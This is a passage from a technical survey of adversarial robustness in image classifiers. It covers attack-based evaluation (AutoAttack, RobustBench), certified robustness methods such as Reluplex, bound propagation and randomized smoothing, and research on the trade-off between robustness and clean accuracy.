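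The defence held up partly because it leaves gradients usable. Attacks on it succeed about half the time, so the gradients are evidently guiding them to errors, and its designers' evaluation included all the checks for masked gradients. Mądry and colleagues also tested the search by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. This is good evidence of robustness but not proof, because the conjecture doesn't cover other kinds of attack and restarts of one method can all miss the same isolated error.

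The strength of the attack used in training also matters. Networks trained against the fast gradient sign method usually remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks. One reason, according to Mądry and colleagues, is that when the changes are large, the networks learn to handle only the narrow range of changes that method produces. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained against the strong attack assigned every image to the same class.

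### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2020, readers of a new paper could hardly tell a good defence from a badly tested one. Croce and Hein (2020) addressed this problem in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to get wrong. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

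Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust the step size automatically. They begin with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. One of the two replaces the usual loss with a ratio of differences between scores. If the three highest scores are 10, 7 and 2, with the correct class first, the ratio is (10 − 7)/(10 − 2) = 0.375. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so large scores can't flatten this loss as they flattened the ordinary loss in the distilled networks. The third attack, FAB, looks for the nearest point with a different label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients.

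Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than 10 percentage points. A CIFAR-10 network with a claimed robust accuracy of 66.9% scored 26.9%, below the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, which scored 44.0%, only three points less than claimed. Weak attacks had therefore produced a misleading ranking as well as inflated scores. When researchers tested ImageNet classifiers on new photographs, by contrast, scores fell but the ranking mostly stayed the same.

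The results for a network with the k-winners-take-all defence show how much depends on the search:

| Attack | Robust accuracy measured |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 79.28% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| Gradient descent, usual loss | 39.99% |
| Gradient descent, ratio of scores | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 18.50% |

FAB found no adversarial examples. Even the combined figure was probably far too high, since a tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a network with the same defence to 0.16%. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, which seems right.

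*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, deals with this limitation partly by restricting entry. It excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that make random choices, and networks that run an optimisation for each input. These features tend to defeat standard attacks without making a network much more robust. The organisers run the evaluation themselves, flag results that look unreliable, and record a lower figure if anyone finds a stronger attack. The restrictions may keep out a good defence, but they make the remaining scores much easier to believe.

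Scores have risen since 2021, when the leading CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 66.56% for changes of up to 8 brightness steps. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives 75.28% for the top network, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. An attacker can still make this network mislabel about one in five of the images it otherwise labels correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different network of the same design in first place, so the two papers may have consulted the leaderboard at different times.

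Robust accuracy is lower on harder tasks. The 38 networks that Bunzel lists for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, average 32.1% at the same budget. The 30 ImageNet networks average 46.7% at half the budget. Like all robust accuracies measured by attacks, these figures are upper bounds.

### Minimum-norm attack ensembles

AutoAttack remains the standard tool, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes, but it measures robustness at a single budget, and which of two networks scores higher can depend on that budget. Suppose one network's nearest error is 10 steps away from every image, while another's is 6 steps away for half the images and 20 for the rest. At a budget of 8, the first network is 100% robust and the second is 50% robust. At a budget of 12, the first falls to 0% and the second stays at 50%.

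*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measures the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget. It uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error, as the 2013 search did. The size of that change for each image is enough to draw the curve, because the image counts as robust at every smaller budget. Changing the budget changed the rank of nearly every defence in the comparison. Under L2 distance, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places.

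They also address the problem that a high score may come from either a strong defence or a weak attack. For each image they take the smallest change found by any attack in a large pool, and call the resulting curve the attack frontier. The gap between one attack's curve and the frontier shows how much that attack misses. Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so they build smaller ensembles by repeatedly giving more computation to whichever attack closes the gap fastest for the amount it uses.

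The L2 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences kept out of this process, using 4,000 passes through the network compared with up to 7,566 for AutoAttack. Under L∞, the distance used in most of the results above, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10 of the 13, so AutoAttack was still the better test for some networks. The frontier is also limited by the attacks in the pool. If they all miss the same error, the measured gap is zero and the error goes unnoticed.

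## Proofs of robustness for individual classifiers

A certificate is a proof that a classifier's label cannot change anywhere within a stated distance of a given input. It covers every change within that distance, whereas a failed attack shows only that one search found no error.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate for the chosen budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 network with a wide gap between the two bounds. With changes of up to 2 brightness steps, the leading tool certified 60.28% of 10,000 test images. For another 14.33%, it reached its 1,000-second limit without an answer. The network's robust accuracy is therefore between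 60.28% and 74.61%.

### Proof by cases in a small network

Developers built most verification tools for networks of ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. Here is an invented network with two inputs and two such units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

g = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.2

The label is "cat" if g is positive and "dog" otherwise. The input (0.5, 0.4) gives h₁ = 0.9, h₂ = 0.1 and g = 0.5, so its label is "cat". If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1, then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Nobody can try every pair of values, but each unit is either on or off, and the network is linear for each combination of on and off units.

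The sum x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.7, so the first unit is always on. The difference x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.1 to 0.3, which leaves two cases for the second unit:

- **Off:** g = x₁ + x₂ − 0.2. Here x₂ is at least as large as x₁, which is at least 0.4, so g is at least 0.6.
- **On:** g = (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2 = −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.2. This is smallest at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.1.

Since g is positive in both cases, the label can't change. With a budget of 0.15, the same check finds a counterexample at (0.65, 0.25), where g = −0.1. An exact method like this one always ends in a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time.

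Checking every combination of "on" and "off" ReLU units may take a long time, because n units can produce 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units that is about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Their algorithm, Reluplex, avoids most of the cases in practice. It looks for a counterexample by solving the network's linear equations while temporarily letting some ReLU units hold impossible values. It then corrects those units one at a time, and splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only after five corrections have failed to settle it. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to fix the state of all the others.

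### Bound propagation

A faster approach skips the cases and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. In the small network, h₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.3, so g is at least

0.7 − 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.1

The label is safe, but this calculation doesn't prove it, because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.6. No input has both values of x₁. The method is sound, meaning it never certifies an input that has an error within the budget, but incomplete, meaning it can fail to certify a robust one.

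Keeping track of how the units depend on the inputs gives a better bound. For z between −0.1 and 0.3, max(0, z) is never above the straight line 0.75(z + 0.1). Putting that line in place of the second unit gives

g ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 1.5(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) − 0.2 = −0.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 0.35

The right-hand side is never below 0.1, so this proves robustness without splitting. In deep networks the errors from such lines build up, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers usually give sound but incomplete answers on large networks. The best tools in the 2026 competition combine the two ideas by propagating linear bounds, splitting an uncertain unit if the bounds are inconclusive, and repeating.

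### From collision avoidance to ImageNet

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and advises a turn or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Engineers had tested earlier designs in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests can't rule out a fault between the simulated points. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Checking another property took over four and a half days of computing, and the check still timed out on four networks.

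In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 standard problems on these networks with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. These proofs can cover whole regions of inputs, not just the surroundings of one point, because the five inputs have physical meanings and an engineer can specify the region that matters.

Verification has also worked on much larger networks. The winning tool proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. The properties covered changes to as little as a single pixel and as many as all 150,528 input values. But parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The same tool solved only 38 of 60 problems from six much smaller image classifiers, though the problems were chosen to include many that had timed out before.

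### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, took a different route, which never looks inside the network. They replace a base classifier with a smoothed one, whose label for an image is the one the base classifier gives most often when Gaussian noise is added. Certifying an image takes four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 copies of the image, each with noise of standard deviation σ, and note the most common label.
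2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that label comes up.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound p on the label's true probability, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above ½, certify the label for all changes with an L2 size below R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is again the cumulative bell curve. Otherwise, abstain.

The formula comes from asking how badly things could go, given only p. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Of all the regions that contain a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses most is a half-space with its boundary at right angles to δ, as in the model of errors in noise. After the move, the label's probability is still at least

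Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). For example, if p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the radius is about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same label. The true probability may still be slightly below 1. If it were p, the chance of 100,000 agreements would be p^100,000, so the bound at 99.9% confidence is the p that makes this equal to 0.001:

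p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

Φ⁻¹(p) is then about 3.8, so the certified radius is about 3.8σ, the largest possible for any image with this many samples. A million copies, all classified the same way, would raise the radius only to about 4.3σ.

So sampling can give a worst-case guarantee, with a stated confidence, when a theorem links the average to the worst case. This is an exception to Goodfellow and Papernot's argument that testing can only put a lower bound on failures. But it relies on the i.i.d. assumption, which holds here because the tester generates the noise and isn't guaranteed for photographs from the world. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, and the base network may be as fragile as before.

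The toy classifier with slivers of "dog" around every multiple of 0.001 has an error within 0.0005 of every input, and at 0.5 it is wrong even without an attack. But with noise of σ = 0.01, only about one noisy copy in a million lands in a sliver, so a vote of 100,000 copies would be unanimous for "cat" about 90% of the time. A unanimous vote certifies a radius of 0.038, which is 76 times the budget at which the base classifier fails at every input.

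Smoothing has practical drawbacks. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds in 2019, although a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. An attacker can also alter an image so that the vote is nearly tied and the classifier abstains. The 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately, so up to ten of 10,000 certificates might be expected to be false.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

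Another way to get certificates is to build a network that cannot amplify changes to its input. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses layers that each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, mainly orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing distances. The product bound for the whole network is then 1, compared with about 793,000 for AlexNet. If the top score leads the next by 0.2, no change with an L2 size below about 0.14 (36/255) can alter the label. Computing this certificate requires no sampling or case splits, so the method works for networks with up to 2 billion parameters.

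The table gives results from Hu and colleagues for L2 budgets and from Ladner and colleagues for L∞ budgets.

| Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At 8 brightness steps, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of about 75% as measured by attacks, more than twice the certified figure. The attacks may have missed some errors, but much of the gap comes from differences between the networks, since the certifiable one labels only 57.2% of unaltered images correctly. Progress on ReLU networks is also slow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) raised the best certified accuracies for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet,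 a smaller version of ImageNet, by an average of 0.37 percentage points.

Smoothing still does better than the deterministic method at larger L2 radii. In 2019 it certified 37% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 1. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at a radius of 1.5. On CIFAR-10, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 78.2% at a radius of 0.5 and 40.5% at a radius of 1.

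These radii are small for an ImageNet photograph. The changes that made a network classify photographs as ostriches in 2013 had a size of about 2.5, and the 2019 classifiers had a certified accuracy of only 12% at a radius of 3.

Certificates for language models are at an earlier stage. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, report end-to-end verification of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The verification covers small changes to the lists of numbers that represent the words. These changes reach only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest replacement of one token (a word or part of a word) by another, so the verification doesn't cover any actual edit to the text. The end-to-end results also rely on a sampled estimate of the approximation error, multiplied by a safety factor, so they are weaker than a full proof.

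### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's label stays the same within a given radius of an image, but not that the label is correct. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" would have a certificate of unlimited radius for every picture. Certified accuracy counts only images that are both certified and correctly labeled, so it can be measured only on test images, whose correct labels are known. Applying that figure to future photographs again requires the i.i.d. assumption. A user can certify each new image but will still not know whether its label is correct.

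Certifying every legitimate input in advance would require a description of them all. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that nobody can list the natural images a classifier will receive, and that the region where a label should stay constant is probably larger and less regular than the usual neighbourhoods. Text can be listed in principle, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences, which is far too many in practice. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier which only queries the model may need as many queries as there are inputs. Proofs about all inputs are feasible only when a compact rule describes the inputs, as one did for the collision-avoidance networks.

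The proof may also contain a mistake. Verifiers' calculations usually treat networks as using exact numbers, but networks run on rounded ones. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding in Reluplex itself meant its answers were not guaranteed. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or left out a required counterexample. The winner did so once, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs of their positive verdicts.

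Even a correct proof may concern a property of little practical use. In one set of problems in the competition, tools try to prove that an indoor robot's classifier keeps its label when the camera moves. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 cases, but the movements are only about a hundredth of a millimetre, or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. In the collision-avoidance study, by contrast, one property was too strict. Katz and colleagues tried to prove that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower, and found counterexamples in 35 networks. The behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice.

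## The accuracy lost when classifiers are made robust

Classifiers that resist small changes to images usually make more mistakes on unaltered ones. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues labels 87.3% of the ordinary test images correctly. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports 95.2% for a network with ordinary training. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of about 8 percentage points is unavoidable or due only to the limits of current training methods.

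### A task where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one reliable feature and d weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_(d+1) = ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1

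Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The first feature gives the right label 95% of the time, and each weak feature does so only about 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the average.

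An attacker who changes every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class, and their average gives the wrong label 99.87% of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't change its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against L∞ changes of 2η or more is at most

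pδ / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, where δ is the classifier's error rate on clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%.

The 19% comes from inputs where the first feature and the weak ones point to different labels. In 5% of unaltered inputs, the first feature points to the wrong label. A classifier with a 1% error rate can follow it in at most a fifth of those cases and must follow the weak features in the rest. By flipping the weak features, the attacker creates the same conflict in the other 95% of inputs, where the first feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two situations, so it still follows the first feature at most a fifth of the time, which limits its accuracy under attack to 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19.

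This argument does not depend on the amount of training data, so collecting more would not help. A classifier that uses only the first feature scores 95% on both clean and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for one common type of linear classifier, ordinary training leads to over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training leads to the classifier that uses only the first feature.

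### Choosing the balance with TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed a training method called TRADES that lets the user choose how much accuracy to give up. They split the robust error into two parts:

R_rob(f) = R_nat(f) + R_bdy(f)

R_nat is the ordinary error rate. R_bdy, the boundary error, is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within the perturbation budget of a different label. TRADES minimises a smooth stand-in for this sum:

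E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The first term penalises wrong answers on unaltered images. The second penalises the largest shift in output that an allowed change to the image can cause, whether or not the original output was correct. A larger 1/λ gives more weight to the second term. The table shows the effect of 1/λ on a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 brightness steps.

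| Weight on stability (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight on robustness grows, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST digits, going from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the loss depends heavily on the task.

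Zhang and colleagues also give an example of an unavoidable trade-off, but it is less convincing than the task with weak features. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier has a robust error of 100%, because a change of ε can always move an input into a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an ordinary error and a robust error of 50%. But the perfect classifier's supposed errors are correct answers, because the other label is correct in the new stripe. The example shows what goes wrong when the allowed change is too large for the task, and doesn't show how much accuracy a classifier must lose to resist changes that people can't see.

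### Whether photographs require a trade-off

If classes of photographs were as close together as those stripes, robustness would have to reduce accuracy. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked how close they are by measuring the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images in the last two sets.

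| Images | Usual budget | Nearest training images of different classes | Nearest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| A subset of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

They then proved that when classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect accuracy even against changes of size r. This classifier picks the class nearest to the input. An image changed by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other. For the CIFAR-10 images, r would be 0.106, over three times the usual limit on changes.

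This result does not apply to the task invented by Tsipras and colleagues, whose classes overlap because the noise in the weak features has no limit and the reliable feature is sometimes wrong. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

Their measurements support a narrower claim. They acknowledge that distances between collected images don't prove that the underlying classes are separate, although close pairs must be rare. A bigger problem is that an L∞ distance of 0.212 requires only one pixel value to differ by that much, which is probably true of almost any two photographs that aren't near-duplicates. Shuffling the labels would leave the classes looking nearly as well separated, but would make the label of a new photograph impossible to predict. Like the earlier half-space estimates, separation shows that a robust classifier exists but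 doesn't show that anyone could train it.

Raghunathan and colleagues point instead to human vision, which is both accurate and robust to changes too small to see. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument and replied that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. This reply has some force, because if the last few points of a network's accuracy come from non-robust features, human vision doesn't show that a robust classifier could get those points another way.

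### Changing the definition of robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, traced part of the conflict to the quantity that adversarial training minimises. Suppose an image has a 90% chance of being a cat, and a slightly blurrier version within the budget has a 70% chance. The usual robust error compares the model's output for the blurrier image with the original's 90%, so it penalises a model that correctly outputs 70%. Even the true probabilities therefore don't minimise the error.

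Their replacement, called SCORE (for "self-consistent robust error"), compares the output at each altered image x′ with the true probabilities at x′:

E[ max over allowed x′ of KL( p(y|x′) ‖ p_θ(y|x′) ) ]

Here p is the true distribution, p_θ is the model's, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The true probabilities now give an error of zero, so with unlimited data the best model is both accurate and robust by this measure.

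Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so Pang and colleagues minimised a related quantity. In practice, they replaced the KL term in existing methods with a squared difference. For a large CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 61%. The new definition changes only the training. The test is no easier, because a prediction still counts as wrong if it differs from the original image's label.

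SCORE therefore removes only one cause of the loss. Pang and colleagues say that a trade-off remains in practice because training data are limited.

### What more data can recover

Adversarial training can make a model worse on average, even though the altered images it adds have correct labels. Raghunathan and colleagues explain how this can happen using a simple linear model, like the one in this example. Suppose y always equals x₁, the first of three inputs, and that of all the weights that fit its data, the learner picks those with the smallest sum of squares. Its only training example is (0, 0, 1) with y = 0, so it sets every weight to zero.

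Adding the correct example (1, 1, 0) with y = 1 makes the learner set the weights on x₁ and x₂ to ½ each. The weight on x₁ is now closer to its true value of 1, but the weight on x₂, which was correct, is now wrong. If the inputs are independent with mean zero, and x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ variance 9, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5. With enough examples to determine all three weights, the error would be zero.

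If limited data cause the loss, extra images should reduce it. Schmidt and colleagues had shown that robustness can need many more examples than accuracy does, and Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in the same simple model the additional examples don't need labels. They turned this into a method called robust self-training:

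1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of new images.
3. Train a robust classifier on both sets.

With 500,000 extra images for CIFAR-10, TRADES improved from 84.9% to 89.7% clean accuracy and from 55.4% to 62.5% robust accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues tried the same images with the adversarial training method from Mądry and colleagues:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
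|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images raised both scores of the adversarially trained network. They also helped ordinary training, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows, where robustness lowers accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 7.9 without the extra images. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training removes the loss of accuracy in linear regression, but the proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data and a true rule that is linear, free of noise and already robust.

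Tsipras and colleagues found instead that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on digits, but reduced it as the training set grew. The two findings could both be right. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theoretical study by Min and others in which the accuracy loss first grows with more data and then shrinks to nothing, provided the attacker's changes are small. If the changes are large enough to alter the correct answer, the loss never goes away.

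Whether robust training lowers clean accuracy also depends on the kind of change the network is trained to handle. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to handle rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts, robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

Better training can recover some accuracy without new images. Yang and colleagues found that robust networks did far better on their training images than on test images. Adding dropout to TRADES on the house numbers raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used smaller changes for training images that an attack can make the network misclassify with a tenth of the usual budget. This improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness.

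### VanillaBench

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean and robust accuracy but not what an ordinary network would have scored. For VanillaBench, published in July 2026, Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models listed on RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. The table shows how many points the robust models fall short on average.

| Images and budget | Robust models | Gap to the same or a similar architecture | Gap using exact matches only | Gap to the best ordinary model |
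|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The matched comparison gives the better estimate of how much robust training reduces accuracy. The gap between a robust model and the best ordinary model also reflects differences in design, size and training data, though it matters to a buyer who could choose the ordinary model instead.

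Bunzel counts two robust models that beat their matched baselines, one on CIFAR-10 by 0.40 points and one on ImageNet by 0.39. In discussing the CIFAR-10 L2 results, Bunzel mentions a third, the most robust model in that group, which is 0.17 points ahead. Both CIFAR-10 margins are within the sampling error of a 10,000-image test, and both baselines have similar rather than identical architectures to the robust models. The ImageNet baseline has the same architecture as the robust model, but it was trained with an older recipe, and Bunzel notes that improved recipes exist. These cases show that the loss can be close to zero, but they are poor evidence that robust training improves accuracy.

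The study's main weakness is that 94 of the 184 baselines Bunzel found come from a related architecture. WideResNet-70-16, a popular design for robust models, had no published accuracy for ordinary training, so Bunzel used the 95.34% accuracy of a smaller network, WideResNet-40-8. A larger ordinary network might have scored higher, which would make the true gap wider. On CIFAR-100, however, the gap is smaller when only the ten exact matches are counted, so the approximate matches may not always understate it.

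The baselines are also published figures, not results from new training runs under the same conditions. About a quarter of the robust models in the largest group used extra data, which tends to make them look better in a comparison with ordinary networks that had none. The newest robust model dates from 2024.

The gaps have narrowed over time. The average clean accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 84.6% in 2020 to 91.4% in 2024 on CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget, and from 60.3% to 77.4% on ImageNet. The best ordinary models barely improved over those years, so most of these gains narrowed the gap. The gap remains much larger on CIFAR-100, where the most robust model has a clean accuracy of 75.1%, about 20 points below the approximate baseline.

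### Proved and observed losses

All the proofs that robustness must reduce accuracy concern artificial data. The task with weak features is one example. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training in its setting loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data, except in one special case where it loses none. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model in which an attack can overturn the useful feature of hard examples. In this model, training on more hard examples raises clean accuracy on new hard examples but lowers robust accuracy on them.

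None of these proofs covers photographs, and the separation result shows that at least the standard sets of labelled images don't force a choice between accuracy and robustness. The loss on photographs appears in nearly all of the models in VanillaBench, but the smallest possible loss could be lower than in the networks people have trained so far. Researchers generally tuned these models for robust accuracy, because RobustBench ranks models by it, and the TRADES results show how much clean accuracy can depend on what a model is tuned for.

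### Selecting models by clean accuracy

An observed trade-off is enough to make clean accuracy a risky way to choose between models. Of the four CIFAR-10 networks in the table from Raghunathan and colleagues, the one with the highest clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of 0.3%. Someone who tuned TRADES by clean accuracy would choose the smallest weight on stability, which gives the least robust network. In the task from Tsipras and colleagues, raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers the highest possible robust accuracy from 95% to 19%.

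This may also have happened among ordinary networks, whose designers were competing on accuracy and not on robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and fitted a curve to the size of the L∞ change needed to make each one output the label it considered least likely:

distance = (4.3 ln(1 − accuracy) + 8.5) / 100

The curve gives a distance of about 0.046 for a network with 60% accuracy and 0.016 for one with 80%. The more accurate networks were easier to fool, but the networks also differed in design, so this doesn't prove that pursuing accuracy made them fragile. Pang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks that generalised better were also more robust.

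The more robust of two models sometimes has higher clean accuracy too. With the extra images, robust self-training beat plain TRADES on both clean and robust accuracy, so ranking the two by either measure would have put the better network first. But even if someone built a robust network with no loss of accuracy, a contest scored on clean accuracy would only rank it level with a fragile one.

Choosing the less robust model is sometimes reasonable. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will mostly meet ordinary street signs, so its designers may be tempted to give up robustness for accuracy. Of the two CIFAR-10 networks trained with extra images, the ordinary one is 4.6 points more accurate on unaltered images and 58.2 points less accurate on attacked ones, so it makes fewer errors overall if less than about 7% of inputs are attacked (4.6/62.8). This calculation treats all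 errors as equally harmful, which is doubtful when an attacker chooses which errors to cause.

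## Physical trials and attacks on deployed systems

Whether robustness is worth some loss of accuracy depends on how often people attack deployed classifiers and whether laboratory attacks work on them. In most laboratory attacks, the attacker sets the exact pixel values the network receives. If the input comes from a camera, the attacker can only change the scene, and blur, noise and lighting also affect the image.

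### Printed photographs

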